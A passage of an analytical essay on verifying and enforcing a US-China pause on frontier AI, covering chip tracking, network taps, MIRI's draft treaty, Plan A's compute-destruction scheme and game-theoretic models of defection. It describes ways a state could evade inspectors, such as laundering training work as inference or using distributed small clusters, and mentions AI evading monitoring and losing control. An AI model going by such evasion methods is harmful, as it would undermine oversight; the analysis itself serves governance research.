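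Chips sold before the deal are harder to find, because no complete register of them exists. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of public data, covers more than 500 large systems, which it estimates are only 10–20% of those in existence. Governments could find more through sales records and intelligence. Once inspectors know about a site, they can count its chips and install cameras to check that none leave. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), such inspections could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

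A more advanced option is for chips to prove their location. A chip answers a coded message from a server at a known location, and the delay shows the farthest away it could be. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. If a chip stopped answering, inspectors would visit.

Electricity use also exposes large sites. The biggest AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 chips and use as much power as a medium-sized city. Satellites can already photograph their buildings and cooling equipment, and grid records show the load. But 16 H100 chips draw only about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as fifteen American homes. A government can also disguise a large power supply. The AI Futures Project's worst case is a covert Chinese project under a hydroelectric dam.

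Inspectors can also talk to people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments could keep track of where they work, interview them and protect whistleblowers. A halt in publishing can also be a clue. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected an American bomb project because American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission.

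If a secret project employs 200 people and each has a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 63%. If each has a 0.1% chance, the overall chance is 18%. Fear of prison would lower these chances, as would keeping most of the staff ignorant of what they are working on.

With Gan's payoffs, a 32% chance of timely discovery deters cheating, and inspectors could reach it by combining weaker methods. Six independent methods with a 10% chance each would together have a 47% chance. In practice the methods would not be fully independent, because a government careful enough to hide its electricity use would probably be careful about its staff too.

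### Checking what declared chips are doing

Inspectors can't tell from the location of chips whether the chips are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Most proposals for a pause allow inference, which means running a finished model, because people and businesses already depend on it.

If an agreement banned all use of AI chips, a power meter would be almost enough to check it. If it allows inference but not training, inspectors have to tell the two apart, and if it allows training up to some limit, they have to measure the amount of training. So the speed limits that Amodei prefers are harder to check than a halt, though they may leave less reason to cheat.

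The most developed designs put recording devices called network taps on the cables into and out of a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps that compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but doesn't reveal it. Inspectors receive the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some records at random and the operator has to produce the originals. If the operator has edited them, the hashes won't match.

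The next step is to check that the traffic came from permitted work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes rerunning the declared model on the same inputs, using computers cut off from any network. If the outputs differ from the recorded ones, the data centre was doing something else. Inspectors can limit the work by rerunning only a sample. If they rerun one computation in 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching an operator who fakes 1,000 of them and a 95% chance of catching one who fakes 3,000.

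Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would build the check into the hardware. A tamper-resistant casing would hold the AI chip and a small second processor, which would monitor the chip's work and block anything that broke the rules. The guarantees are "flexible" because the parties could later agree to update the rules. The design could prevent violations rather than only expose them, but a state that learned to defeat the casing could gain a longer lead, as noted earlier. Scher and colleagues treat tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips as still to be developed, and would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips in the meantime.

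Network taps aren't ready either. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring tools for Plan A would take one to two years to prepare. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic questions that engineers have yet to answer, such as whether splitting an optical signal to copy it leaves the signal too weak, and whether manufacturers can make enough secure taps in time. Of the 17 strands of engineering that the approach needs, four were active, six had not started and seven were not on track, according to a progress report from the hardware firm Amodo Design cited by *Fides*, an open-source prototype of a tap.

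### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. Under their draft treaty of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop it, potentially for decades. The treaty would limit the number of arithmetic operations a training run can use.

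| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training below 10²² operations | Free |
| More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in one place | Only in monitored facilities |

Because of the limit on cluster size, the owner of an unmonitored cluster could easily cross the lower limit on training without permission, but not the upper one. Sixteen H100s, which would have cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about 18 days to perform 10²² operations at 40% of their rated speed, and about five years to perform 10²⁴. Common estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twenty times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale.

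A fixed limit on training compute would weaken as algorithms improved. If they kept improving threefold a year, the rate Barnett reports, 10²⁴ operations three years from now would achieve what takes 27 times as many today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better algorithms. Inspectors would check that permitted training uses only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. This check would catch a careless developer, but a government with a secret algorithm has little reason to use it in front of inspectors. Scher and colleagues think their design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but less effective as AI advances.

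### Plan A

Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, also begins with the United States and China, but it relies on openness about research instead of a ban on it. The two countries would locate nearly all existing chips, move them to data centres that both can audit, and gradually raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of top human experts until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe. Developers would have to publish what happens in their research data centres, including training methods, while data centres that serve customers would stay private.

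According to the summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, about 99% of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost billions of dollars, but less than ten billion, and would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre. If these estimates are right, inspections would be cheap relative to what is at stake, and their cost is unlikely to stop a deal.

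Astral Codex Ten puts the share of existing chips that inspectors could trace at a similar 98.5%. It reports the project's calculation that a covert effort using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

As a rough check, Gan's model implies that a project with 1.5% of a leader's compute would do research at about 12% of the leader's speed, so work that takes the leader 18 months at full speed would take it about 12 years. That assumes the leader has all the other chips, which no single developer does. If the leader had a quarter of the world's compute, the hidden project would have 6% as much as the leader and would need about six years, or about 11 with the AI Futures Project's higher estimate of the returns to compute. These estimates leave out what a covert project could learn from published research, which would be plentiful under Plan A. The AI Futures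 Project says in *Additional research for Plan A* that its team disagreed about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

The risk of a covert project is also one reason Plan A has a timetable. If a hidden project needs ten or fifteen years, a deal that achieves its purpose within that time can succeed even if a few chips are unaccounted for. MIRI's halt might last longer than that, so it depends more on stopping secret research.

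### Ways around the inspectors

A cheating developer might use its declared chips as well as hidden ones, a possibility that the estimate for covert projects leaves out. In reinforcement learning, the second main stage of training, a model attempts many tasks and the developer then adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts is inference, so the developer could do it in a monitored data centre, pass it off as customer traffic, and make the adjustments on a much smaller set of hidden chips.

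The updated model would then have to be copied back into the data centre. A full copy of a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take about 28 hours to transfer over a connection limited to 10 megabytes a second. Inspectors could therefore slow this kind of cheating by restricting connections and frequently wiping the chips' memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* concludes that developers could probably work around the milder restrictions, and that stricter ones could probably delay them by at least a year. That would help a treaty whose parties can respond within months, but it would not protect one for a decade.

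A hundred small clusters of 16 H100s, each within MIRI's limit, could together perform 10²⁴ operations in 18 days if they worked as one machine. Ordinary internet connections are too slow for standard training across clusters, but some newer methods exchange updates only occasionally. Developers used one such method to train the 72-billion-parameter model Covenant-72B. It is unclear how well such methods would work for a frontier model.

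Algorithmic research is even harder to detect, since about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight H100s. Inspectors could learn of it only from the researchers, their notes and their conversations. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once someone can train a dangerous model on the kind of hardware a university owns, no agreement between distrustful states can work. Posting each country's inspectors in the other's laboratories wouldn't solve this, because if one laboratory found such an algorithm, both governments would learn of it and neither could check whether the other was using it.

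Plan A's own compute build-up could also leave inspectors very little time. Forethought warns that in the 2030s a single project running a secret intelligence explosion could reach superintelligence within a week. Checking hashes a month later would then be useless.

### Choosing what to limit

Training compute is relatively easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 22 November 2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called loss, where lower is better. OpenAI's figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI expects further transformative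 abilities at around 0.68–0.70.

Under the proposal, each lab would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a particular milestone. Altman and Brockman backed the idea eight days later. Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

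Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with the company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, one of which is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, which can add a great deal of ability. The comparison below comes from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his article. A higher capability index score means a more capable model.

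| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. It would also push labs towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

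Kaplan's other objection is that a lab can change its score by altering how it sets up training or formats the test. This matters more for a limit than for an ordinary benchmark, because a lab close to a limit would want its model to look worse than it is. Even honest labs measure loss with their own code, so until they share a test, outsiders can compare how fast two labs' scores are falling but not the scores themselves.

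Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. A lab would find several measures harder to manipulate than one, but they are also harder to interpret. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the research speedup with unusually good access to the company. Much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about what it showed. If a treaty used such measures to define violations, honest parties could easily accuse each other of cheating.

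### Inspections and secrets

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. A reader who trusts METR can still rely on its conclusions, but a rival government has much less reason to.

Two rival states could often save money by agreeing to build fewer weapons, but each would need to check on the other. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that the openness that reveals cheating can also reveal where a state keeps its weapons and how an enemy could destroy them. An agreement is possible only if inspectors can see enough to detect cheating but not so much that a state that complies becomes less safe, and Coe and Vaynman argue that usually no level of openness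 meets both conditions.

Their argument adds to the earlier models a loss, L, that a state suffers when inspectors expose its secrets. A pause is then worth R − L, and the state will join only if this is at least P. With Gan's payoffs, L can be at most 1.5, even if inspections are free. If inspectors can't reach a 32% chance of timely discovery without causing a greater loss, no deal is workable, even though both sides would prefer a mutual pause to a race.

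Inspectors might learn a country's best algorithms, its citizens' private conversations with chatbots or its military plans. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) expects severe political resistance to detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons. Large commercial data centres should be easier to inspect, though some may also do military work.

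Privacy-preserving checks are meant to reduce L without reducing the chance of detection. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* describes a scheme in which inspectors see only hashes until they issue a challenge. The operator then puts the requested data into a sealed system that gives the inspectors only an answer in an agreed format. Hardware-enabled guarantees could likewise show that a chip had followed the rules without revealing what it computed. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a claim is true without disclosing the data behind it, might eventually replace the sealed system, but they still require a great deal of computation for large models.

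These methods are a good answer to Coe and Vaynman for declared data centres, but they help much less in finding undeclared ones. Even with encryption, someone has to look inside a military base or rely on intelligence from elsewhere to rule out a hidden cluster there.

Plan A deals with commercial secrets in research by publishing them. Pachocki took a small step in that direction when he released OpenAI's loss figures, even though this gave competitors a clearer view of the company. But OpenAI can still decide what to withhold.

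### Whether governments would act on the evidence

Some critics of Plan A think its weak point is the people who would use the monitoring equipment. Officials would have to decide whether a discrepancy in a chip count was a clerical error or a secret project, and then whether to confront a great power over it. In several of the failures the AI Futures Project itself imagines, the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies or leaders underestimate the risks of a step they want to take.

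Scher and colleagues accept that methods for finding secret violations do nothing to prevent open ones. Against open violations, they rely on sanctions, visa bans and, if necessary, action to disrupt the offender's AI project. They say governments don't yet have the political will for the treaty they propose. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%.

Better verification might make some governments more willing to reach an agreement. Harack argues that research now could reduce the cost and security risks of inspections, and so make agreements possible later. This is plausible for a government that wants a mutual pause but fears that its rival would cheat or that inspectors would steal its secrets. Better verification would not persuade a government that would rather race than have both sides pause.

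## First-mover fears and retaliation near decisive capabilities

Grim trigger deters cheating only if the victim can still race afterwards. A cheater with a decisive advantage could prevent that, for instance by wrecking the victim's data centres. Restraint is therefore hardest to keep when one more step might win outright, because the prize for cheating is then largest and the victim may be unable to punish it.

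Suppose that a defection wins permanently with probability z, and that the winner goes on receiving T in every later round. A defector that fails to win receives T once and P from then on, as before. Pausing is at least as good as defecting when

δ(1 − z) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

The right side is the ordinary grim-trigger threshold. On the left, the chance of escaping punishment, z, reduces the weight on the future, δ. With Gan's payoffs (T = 3.2, R = 2.5 and P = 1.0) and δ = 0.9, restraint fails once z is above 65%. If T is 6, it fails above 22%. Even if governments valued the future as much as the present, these limits would rise only to 68% and 30%, so more patience would hardly help.

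These numbers are only an illustration, and the assumption about the winner could be wrong. The winner might receive more than T if it could dictate terms to the world, and would receive far less if it lost control of its AI.

### The fear of being second

The condition applies to a side that is sure its rival will comply. A side with doubts also has to consider what happens if the rival breaks out first. The next table continues the example with T = 3.2 and S = 0.6, under two assumptions: a beaten side receives nothing from the next round on, and if both sides break out together, neither wins and they race.

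| Chance that a breakout wins outright (z) | How sure a side must be that its rival will comply |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3% |
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 60% | 86% |
| Above 65% | Pausing never pays |

When z is 50%, a government that fully trusts its rival should keep the pause, because keeping it is worth 2.5 a round and breaking it is worth 2.2 on average. If the government is only 60% sure that its rival will keep the pause, it should break the pause itself, even though it would prefer that both sides kept it. Forethought sees the same temptation in Plan A, where a project that fears another project will secretly start an intelligence explosion has a reason to start its own first.

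Assurances from the rival may not help, because a state may be unable to bind itself to keep a bargain once it has grown stronger. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave this commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fight, even though war harms both sides and they can usually find a settlement that both prefer.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war over it. The declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 50 to it. Next year its chance will be only 20%, and fighting will be worth 10. The rising state would promise it 55 next year to avoid a war today. But when next year comes, the rising state can cut its offer to 10, and the declining state will have to accept. The declining state foresees this, so it fights now. Robert Powell later argued that large, rapid shifts in power cause many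 wars of this kind.

A state about to build superintelligence is in the position of the rising state. It might sincerely promise not to dominate its rivals, but they could not hold it to that promise afterwards. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider preventive war particularly plausible in these circumstances. A breakout is another, less violent way to act before the balance shifts.

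A pause can solve the commitment problem only if it holds the balance of power steady, so that neither side has to rely on a stronger rival being generous later. If one side is still gaining, or if both can see that monitoring will soon be too slow to catch a breakout, the side that expects to be worse off has a reason to move early.

This can happen even if neither side wants domination. In the security dilemma, which Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. The dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. With AI, they are hard to tell apart because the same chips can serve customers, test safety measures or train a system meant to disarm an enemy. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026)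 add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. They warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to act in a crisis.

### How decisive a lead would be

All of this depends on z, and people disagree greatly about its value. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the argument for a high value: AI able to do any cognitive work could replace most or all labour and greatly speed up economic and technological progress, which would also give the country that controlled it military superiority. If the AI could also do AI research, each generation would help build the next, and a small lead could quickly become a large one. Rendall and colleagues report fears that such a system could locate a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that let nothing through. Either would remove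 the nuclear deterrent that now protects a country that falls behind.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept these premises for part of their paper and then question them. Even if very advanced AI could defeat a country using today's models, it might not defeat a country one step behind. A decisive advantage might require a lead of fifteen steps. Such a lead is hard to build if extra computing power brings diminishing returns, because pushing the frontier forward then takes more of it than catching up does. Laggards can also train their models on a leader's outputs or steal the leader's model. On a common five-level security scale, AI companies are generally at level two or three, while stopping the best-resourced state hackers takes level five.

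Turning a better model into military power could also be slow. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite research on earlier general-purpose technologies suggesting that military strength would still depend on having many weapons such as drones, and robotics has advanced comparatively slowly. A reader of Forethought's critique of Plan A similarly argued that if a research experiment takes a week, no amount of compute will produce the result sooner.

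Fearon doubts that AI would overcome nuclear deterrence. According to Rendall and colleagues, he argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to find or intercept a rival's weapons, and that even a superintelligence would struggle against them. AI might even make nuclear weapons easier to protect. Rendall and colleagues also mention a counterargument, that people guessing whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas guessing how humans could defeat them. This is a good reason not to set z at zero, but it doesn't justify setting it near 100%, since the gorillas couldn't have said how long the humans would take either. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Zvi quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes an "epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those who, like him, don't.

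Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, like Katzke and Futerman, think very fast progress makes losing control of the AI more likely, so an intelligence explosion might also leave nobody with a decisive advantage. But this risk reduces the temptation to break out of an agreement only for leaders who believe it exists.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call none of these doubts conclusive, but they adjust the payoffs to reflect them. They start with the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind, in which a side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both sides pause, 2 if both race and 0 if it pauses alone. The dangers of a race reduce the payoff when both race to 1, and the doubts about a decisive advantage reduce the payoff for racing alone to 3. Racing is then no longer always better than pausing. But a side still gains nothing by pausing if its rival pauses and loses 1 by pausing if its rival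 races, so it should pause only if it is certain that its rival will too. They intend the numbers only as a ranking, and note that the case against racing would be stronger if extinction is much worse than a rival's victory. Even so, their doubts about a decisive advantage make mutual restraint only borderline stable.

The doubts apply most strongly to the claim that a lead of a few weeks or months would be decisive, and less to a project that stays hidden for a year while everyone else makes no progress. So z depends partly on how quickly inspectors find a breakout, since the lead will be smaller the earlier they find it.

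### Sanctions and chip cut-offs

If the threat to resume racing isn't enough, a victim can also threaten a penalty, F, that a defector suffers in every later round if it fails to win. The right side of the condition then becomes (T − R)/(T − P + F). With T = 6 and F = 2, restraint survives until z reaches 44%, compared with 22% without the penalty. But a defector that wins escapes the penalty, so sanctions deter least when a breakout is most likely to succeed.

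Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing an AI agreement, and take severe economic sanctions as the starting point. They think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to fairly small violations. Sanctions suit small violations better than the alternatives do, because a government can impose a few, see what happens and then add more.

The recent record doesn't suggest that governments would find broad sanctions easy to sustain. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China and now lets Nvidia ship its H200 chips there under certain conditions. Forethought attributes the change to Nvidia's lobbying. If a government loosens chip controls because they cost a domestic company sales, a rival may doubt that it would impose much broader sanctions and keep them in place for years.

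A chip cut-off also works slowly, because it leaves the defector with all the chips it already has. In Gan's main example, stopping all new chips on the day a laggard starts cheating, in month 12, would delay its catch-up by less than two months. In practice the cut-off could begin only after someone had discovered the project, so the delay would be even shorter. A cut-off would do more to deter a slow covert project than a final dash. Moreover, a country can threaten to stop selling chips only if it has been selling them, and those sales give its rival more compute to cheat with.

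China could retaliate economically too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on Plan A, lists rare earths, most metals and electrical transformers among the goods in which China leads. Long sanctions would hurt both countries. But of the available responses, sanctions are the least likely to start a war, which is probably the best argument for them.

### The threat of sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a more direct response, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction. Any state that tries to build superintelligence should expect its rivals to derail the project through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks or, as a last resort, physical attacks on its data centres. Sanctions increase the penalty for a failed breakout, whereas sabotage aims to make the breakout fail, which lowers z. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarise the argument,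 sabotage would cost a state much less than a race and be more likely to protect it.

Whether a state would attack depends on how frightened it is. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might take a similar risk if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. The threat of attack is therefore most believable very late in the rival's AI development, when there is least time to carry it out.

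Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that covert methods would keep working. A state-backed project would have far better security than a company has now, and could use its own AI to find and fix weaknesses. Even in wars between countries with strong cyber forces, few cyberattacks have done serious damage to a chosen target. If hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left. They imagine a government that considers firing on a data centre because it wrongly believes its rival is training a very advanced system there. It might make this mistake because the rival has started hiding its work.

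Everyone the threat is meant to deter also has to understand it. A government that thinks superintelligence is far off may not realise how alarming its own project looks until it is attacked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a phrase from nuclear strategy for this danger: there is always someone who doesn't get the word. Nuclear powers know roughly what a nuclear weapon does, but the level of AI that should trigger an attack would keep changing. As algorithms improved, a dangerous project would no longer need a data centre large enough to find and destroy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that sabotage could slow AI for a while but not stop it permanently.

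They don't reject it, because a race would also increase the risk of nuclear war and they cannot tell which risk is greater. If a catastrophe or a rival's victory seemed imminent, even a temporary delay could be worth a lot. But rivals engaged in mutual sabotage would want AI that was good at outmanoeuvring a powerful opponent, and training it for that might encourage the power-seeking that makes AI dangerous.

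Sabotage might be safer as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one. The parties could define in advance which activities would justify an attack, and inspectors could correct some of the mistakes a government would make if it relied on satellite photographs. But the problem Coe and Vaynman describe would be worse under such an agreement, because inspections would reveal the location of a state's chips to a rival that has openly reserved the right to strike them.

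### Compute that a rival can disable

Plan A tries to make the threat of destruction quicker to carry out and less likely to start a war. The AI Futures Project calls its scheme mutually assured compute destruction. Daniel Kokotajlo described two versions to 80,000 Hours and would combine them. In the first, chips stop working unless they keep receiving coded messages from the rival country. In the second, each country builds its new data centres within the other's reach, perhaps with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal collapsed, each government could seize the other's sites, and the staff would presumably destroy the chips to keep them out of enemy hands. Neither country would have to fire missiles at the other's territory. Kokotajlo accepts that this could still lead to a world war, but thinks it less likely than if the data centres were near major cities.

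The scheme would apply to compute built after the deal, so that if the deal collapsed, the two countries would be roughly where they started. Finding hosts may be difficult. One critic whom Zvi quotes did not believe Canadian voters would allow it, but Zvi doesn't think finding hosts would be especially hard if the economics worked out. Kokotajlo would choose another country, and expects several to want the bargaining power they would gain from hosting the data centres.

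In Forethought's critique, Tom Davidson accepts that the scheme is central to Plan A but sees three problems with it. The first is speed. He thinks a breakout in the 2030s could succeed within a week, so even a few days' delay in detecting it might be too long. A defector could also copy its models and algorithms to another location before losing its data centres. Plan A's real-time publication of research would help against an open violation at a declared site, but much less against a defector that had tampered with the monitoring.

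Carrying out the threat might also take too long. A defector could secretly disable the shutdown mechanism in its chips, or fly in troops to defend its data centres. Davidson suggests barring each country's armed forces from the area around its own sites.

His greatest worry is that the victim of a defection would choose not to act. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation stops the United States from attacking Russia. If the United States broke Plan A, China would have to strike first, by destroying American compute. China would know that the United States would destroy Chinese compute in return, so fear of retaliation would protect the defector.

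China might not improve its position by striking. In Plan A's projections for 2040, the United States has 35% of the world's compute and China has 20%. Each would also keep a reserve that the other could not destroy, and these reserves would reflect the balance before the deal, which was much less equal. If the two sides destroyed everything else, China's compute would fall from more than half of America's to about a tenth. Davidson adds that to prevent a quick recovery, they would also have to destroy chip factories and AI-run industry, which by then might be most of the physical economy.

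Kokotajlo replies that the cost is intentional, because governments would threaten destruction over tariffs if it were cheap. Since it is expensive, they would do it only to prevent something that frightened them even more, and would settle lesser disputes by ordinary diplomacy. He accepts that a bluff might fail. If American companies claimed to have found a safe path to superintelligence and other governments half believed them, those governments might be too timid to act, and the United States would go ahead. He thinks even this would be better than the current course, since the world would have gained several years to work on safety.

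Kokotajlo's reply works reasonably well for a single, flagrant breakout, but less well for a defector that advances in small steps, none alarming enough to justify wrecking two economies. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the destruction automatically when they detect a violation. This would remove the risk that a government hesitates, but it would mean trusting the AI not to mistake an unusual training run for a breakout. Rendall and colleagues raise similar concerns about handing nuclear decisions to AI, including the risk that an adversary could manipulate it.

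The essay on whether Plan A is a real deal argues that faster machinery wouldn't help governments recognise when an AI project has become intolerably dangerous. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but there is no equally clear signal for AI, so a panel of experts known for disagreeing among themselves would have to reach a view. A country whose economy relied less on AI than its rival's might also destroy both sides' compute for economic advantage, and each government would have to trust the judgement of whoever led the other. The essay objects most to the lack of any procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". A reply from the plan's side says that its creators discussed how much structure to impose, would welcome a better design, and still consider research transparency plus the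 threat of destruction a large improvement on having neither.

### When the fear supports restraint

A government that fears being second is more inclined to break out of the agreement, but its threat to punish a rival's breakout is also more believable. Which effect is stronger depends on what the government can do once it discovers the rival's breakout.

Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that a victim receives 1 a round if it survives a breakout and races, and 0 if the defector wins. Destroying both sides' compute would stop the breakout but leave the victim with K a round. The victim will therefore destroy the compute only if K is greater than 1 − z, where z is the defector's chance of winning. If K is 0.8, it will act whenever z is above 20%. A breakout with T = 6 is tempting only when z is above 22%, so the threat is credible whenever such a breakout is tempting. If the economy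 comes to depend so heavily on AI that K falls to 0.5, the victim will act only when z is above 50%. Between 22% and 50%, a breakout is worth attempting and the victim would rather race than destroy the compute.

The fear supports restraint when a government can survive its own retaliation in tolerable shape, regards defeat as much worse, and would discover a breakout in time. Both sides must also know that these conditions hold. If discovery is likely to come too late, the same fear gives the government a reason to go first. A large compute build-up shortens the time for discovery and also makes retaliation more harmful to the government that carries it out.

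The threat must also be conditional on a violation. A state that expects an attack even if it complies gains nothing by complying, so each side has to show that it will leave the other's permitted work alone. That is easier if the parties agree in advance on what counts as a violation and on lesser penalties for violations that don't threaten anyone's survival.

Finally, the incentive to defect depends on where the agreement stops AI development. If the parties pause just below a decisive capability, a defector needs only a short head start, and z is high from the first day. With a pause well below that capability, the defector must stay hidden through many months of further progress, which gives its rivals more chances to find it and more time to respond. The halt at existing models that Scher and colleagues propose is therefore safer in this respect than Plan A's eventual pause at the level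 of top human experts.

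## Leaders, laggards and the terms of a freeze

A freeze preserves each side's position on the day it starts, so each side will compare that position with where it expects a race to leave it. Suppose the leader has 60% of the influence over how AI develops, the laggard has 40%, and a race carries a 10% chance of a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If the leader expects a race without a catastrophe to raise its share to 75%, its expected share from racing is 0.9 × 75 = 67.5%, so it refuses to freeze at 60%. If the laggard expects such a race to bring it level, its expected share is 45%, so it refuses to freeze at 40%. The two forecasts can't both be right, but either is enough to prevent a deal. If the chance of catastrophe were 25%, the expected shares from racing would be about 56% for the leader and 37.5% for the laggard, and both would accept the freeze.

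It is unclear whether a leader should expect its lead to grow. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) sets out two views. The first is that an early lead in AGI erodes as rivals invest and imitate. The second is that AGI differs from earlier technologies in ways that could let the leader make its advantage permanent. A leading government that holds the first view should want a freeze while it is still ahead, but if it holds the second, it would give up a great deal by agreeing to a freeze.

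American officials once reasoned in the second way about nuclear arms. In a 1955 memo, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the resulting bargaining power "should not be cheaply relinquished". Fearon (1998) cites the memo in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* as evidence that Dulles and President Eisenhower thought the arms race was costly but expected to outlast the Soviets.

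Official bodies in both China and the United States have made leading in AI a goal. China's State Council said in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world by 2030, and a US national security commission wrote in 2021 that America "must win" the competition (Stafford and Trager, 2022, *The IAEA Solution*). Bessent and Johnson made similar remarks in September 2026. A freeze that kept either country ahead would prevent the other from achieving its stated goal.

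Beijing's response to that month's calls for a slowdown was hostile. Amodei had paired his proposal with continued limits on chip sales to China, and had warned that a Chinese lead would pose a "grave danger", according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Two days later, the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). BriefTea's *China rejects US calls to slow down its AI development* reports that the research firm Omdia thinks Beijing regards the calls as an attempt to secure an American advantage. In December, Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development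 is paramount", according to Faisal's *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (2026). His view is unsurprising, since a freeze would leave China in second place, though as an adviser he does not speak for the government.

### A model with a leader and a laggard

Roussel and colleagues model this asymmetry. Two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing, and four quantities determine what they do:

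- The capability gap is the leader's head start.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
- The cost of lost control, C, measures how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be for both states, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
- Uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overturn a lead.

A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. Pausing removes that risk if the state still wins, but it also slows the state down.

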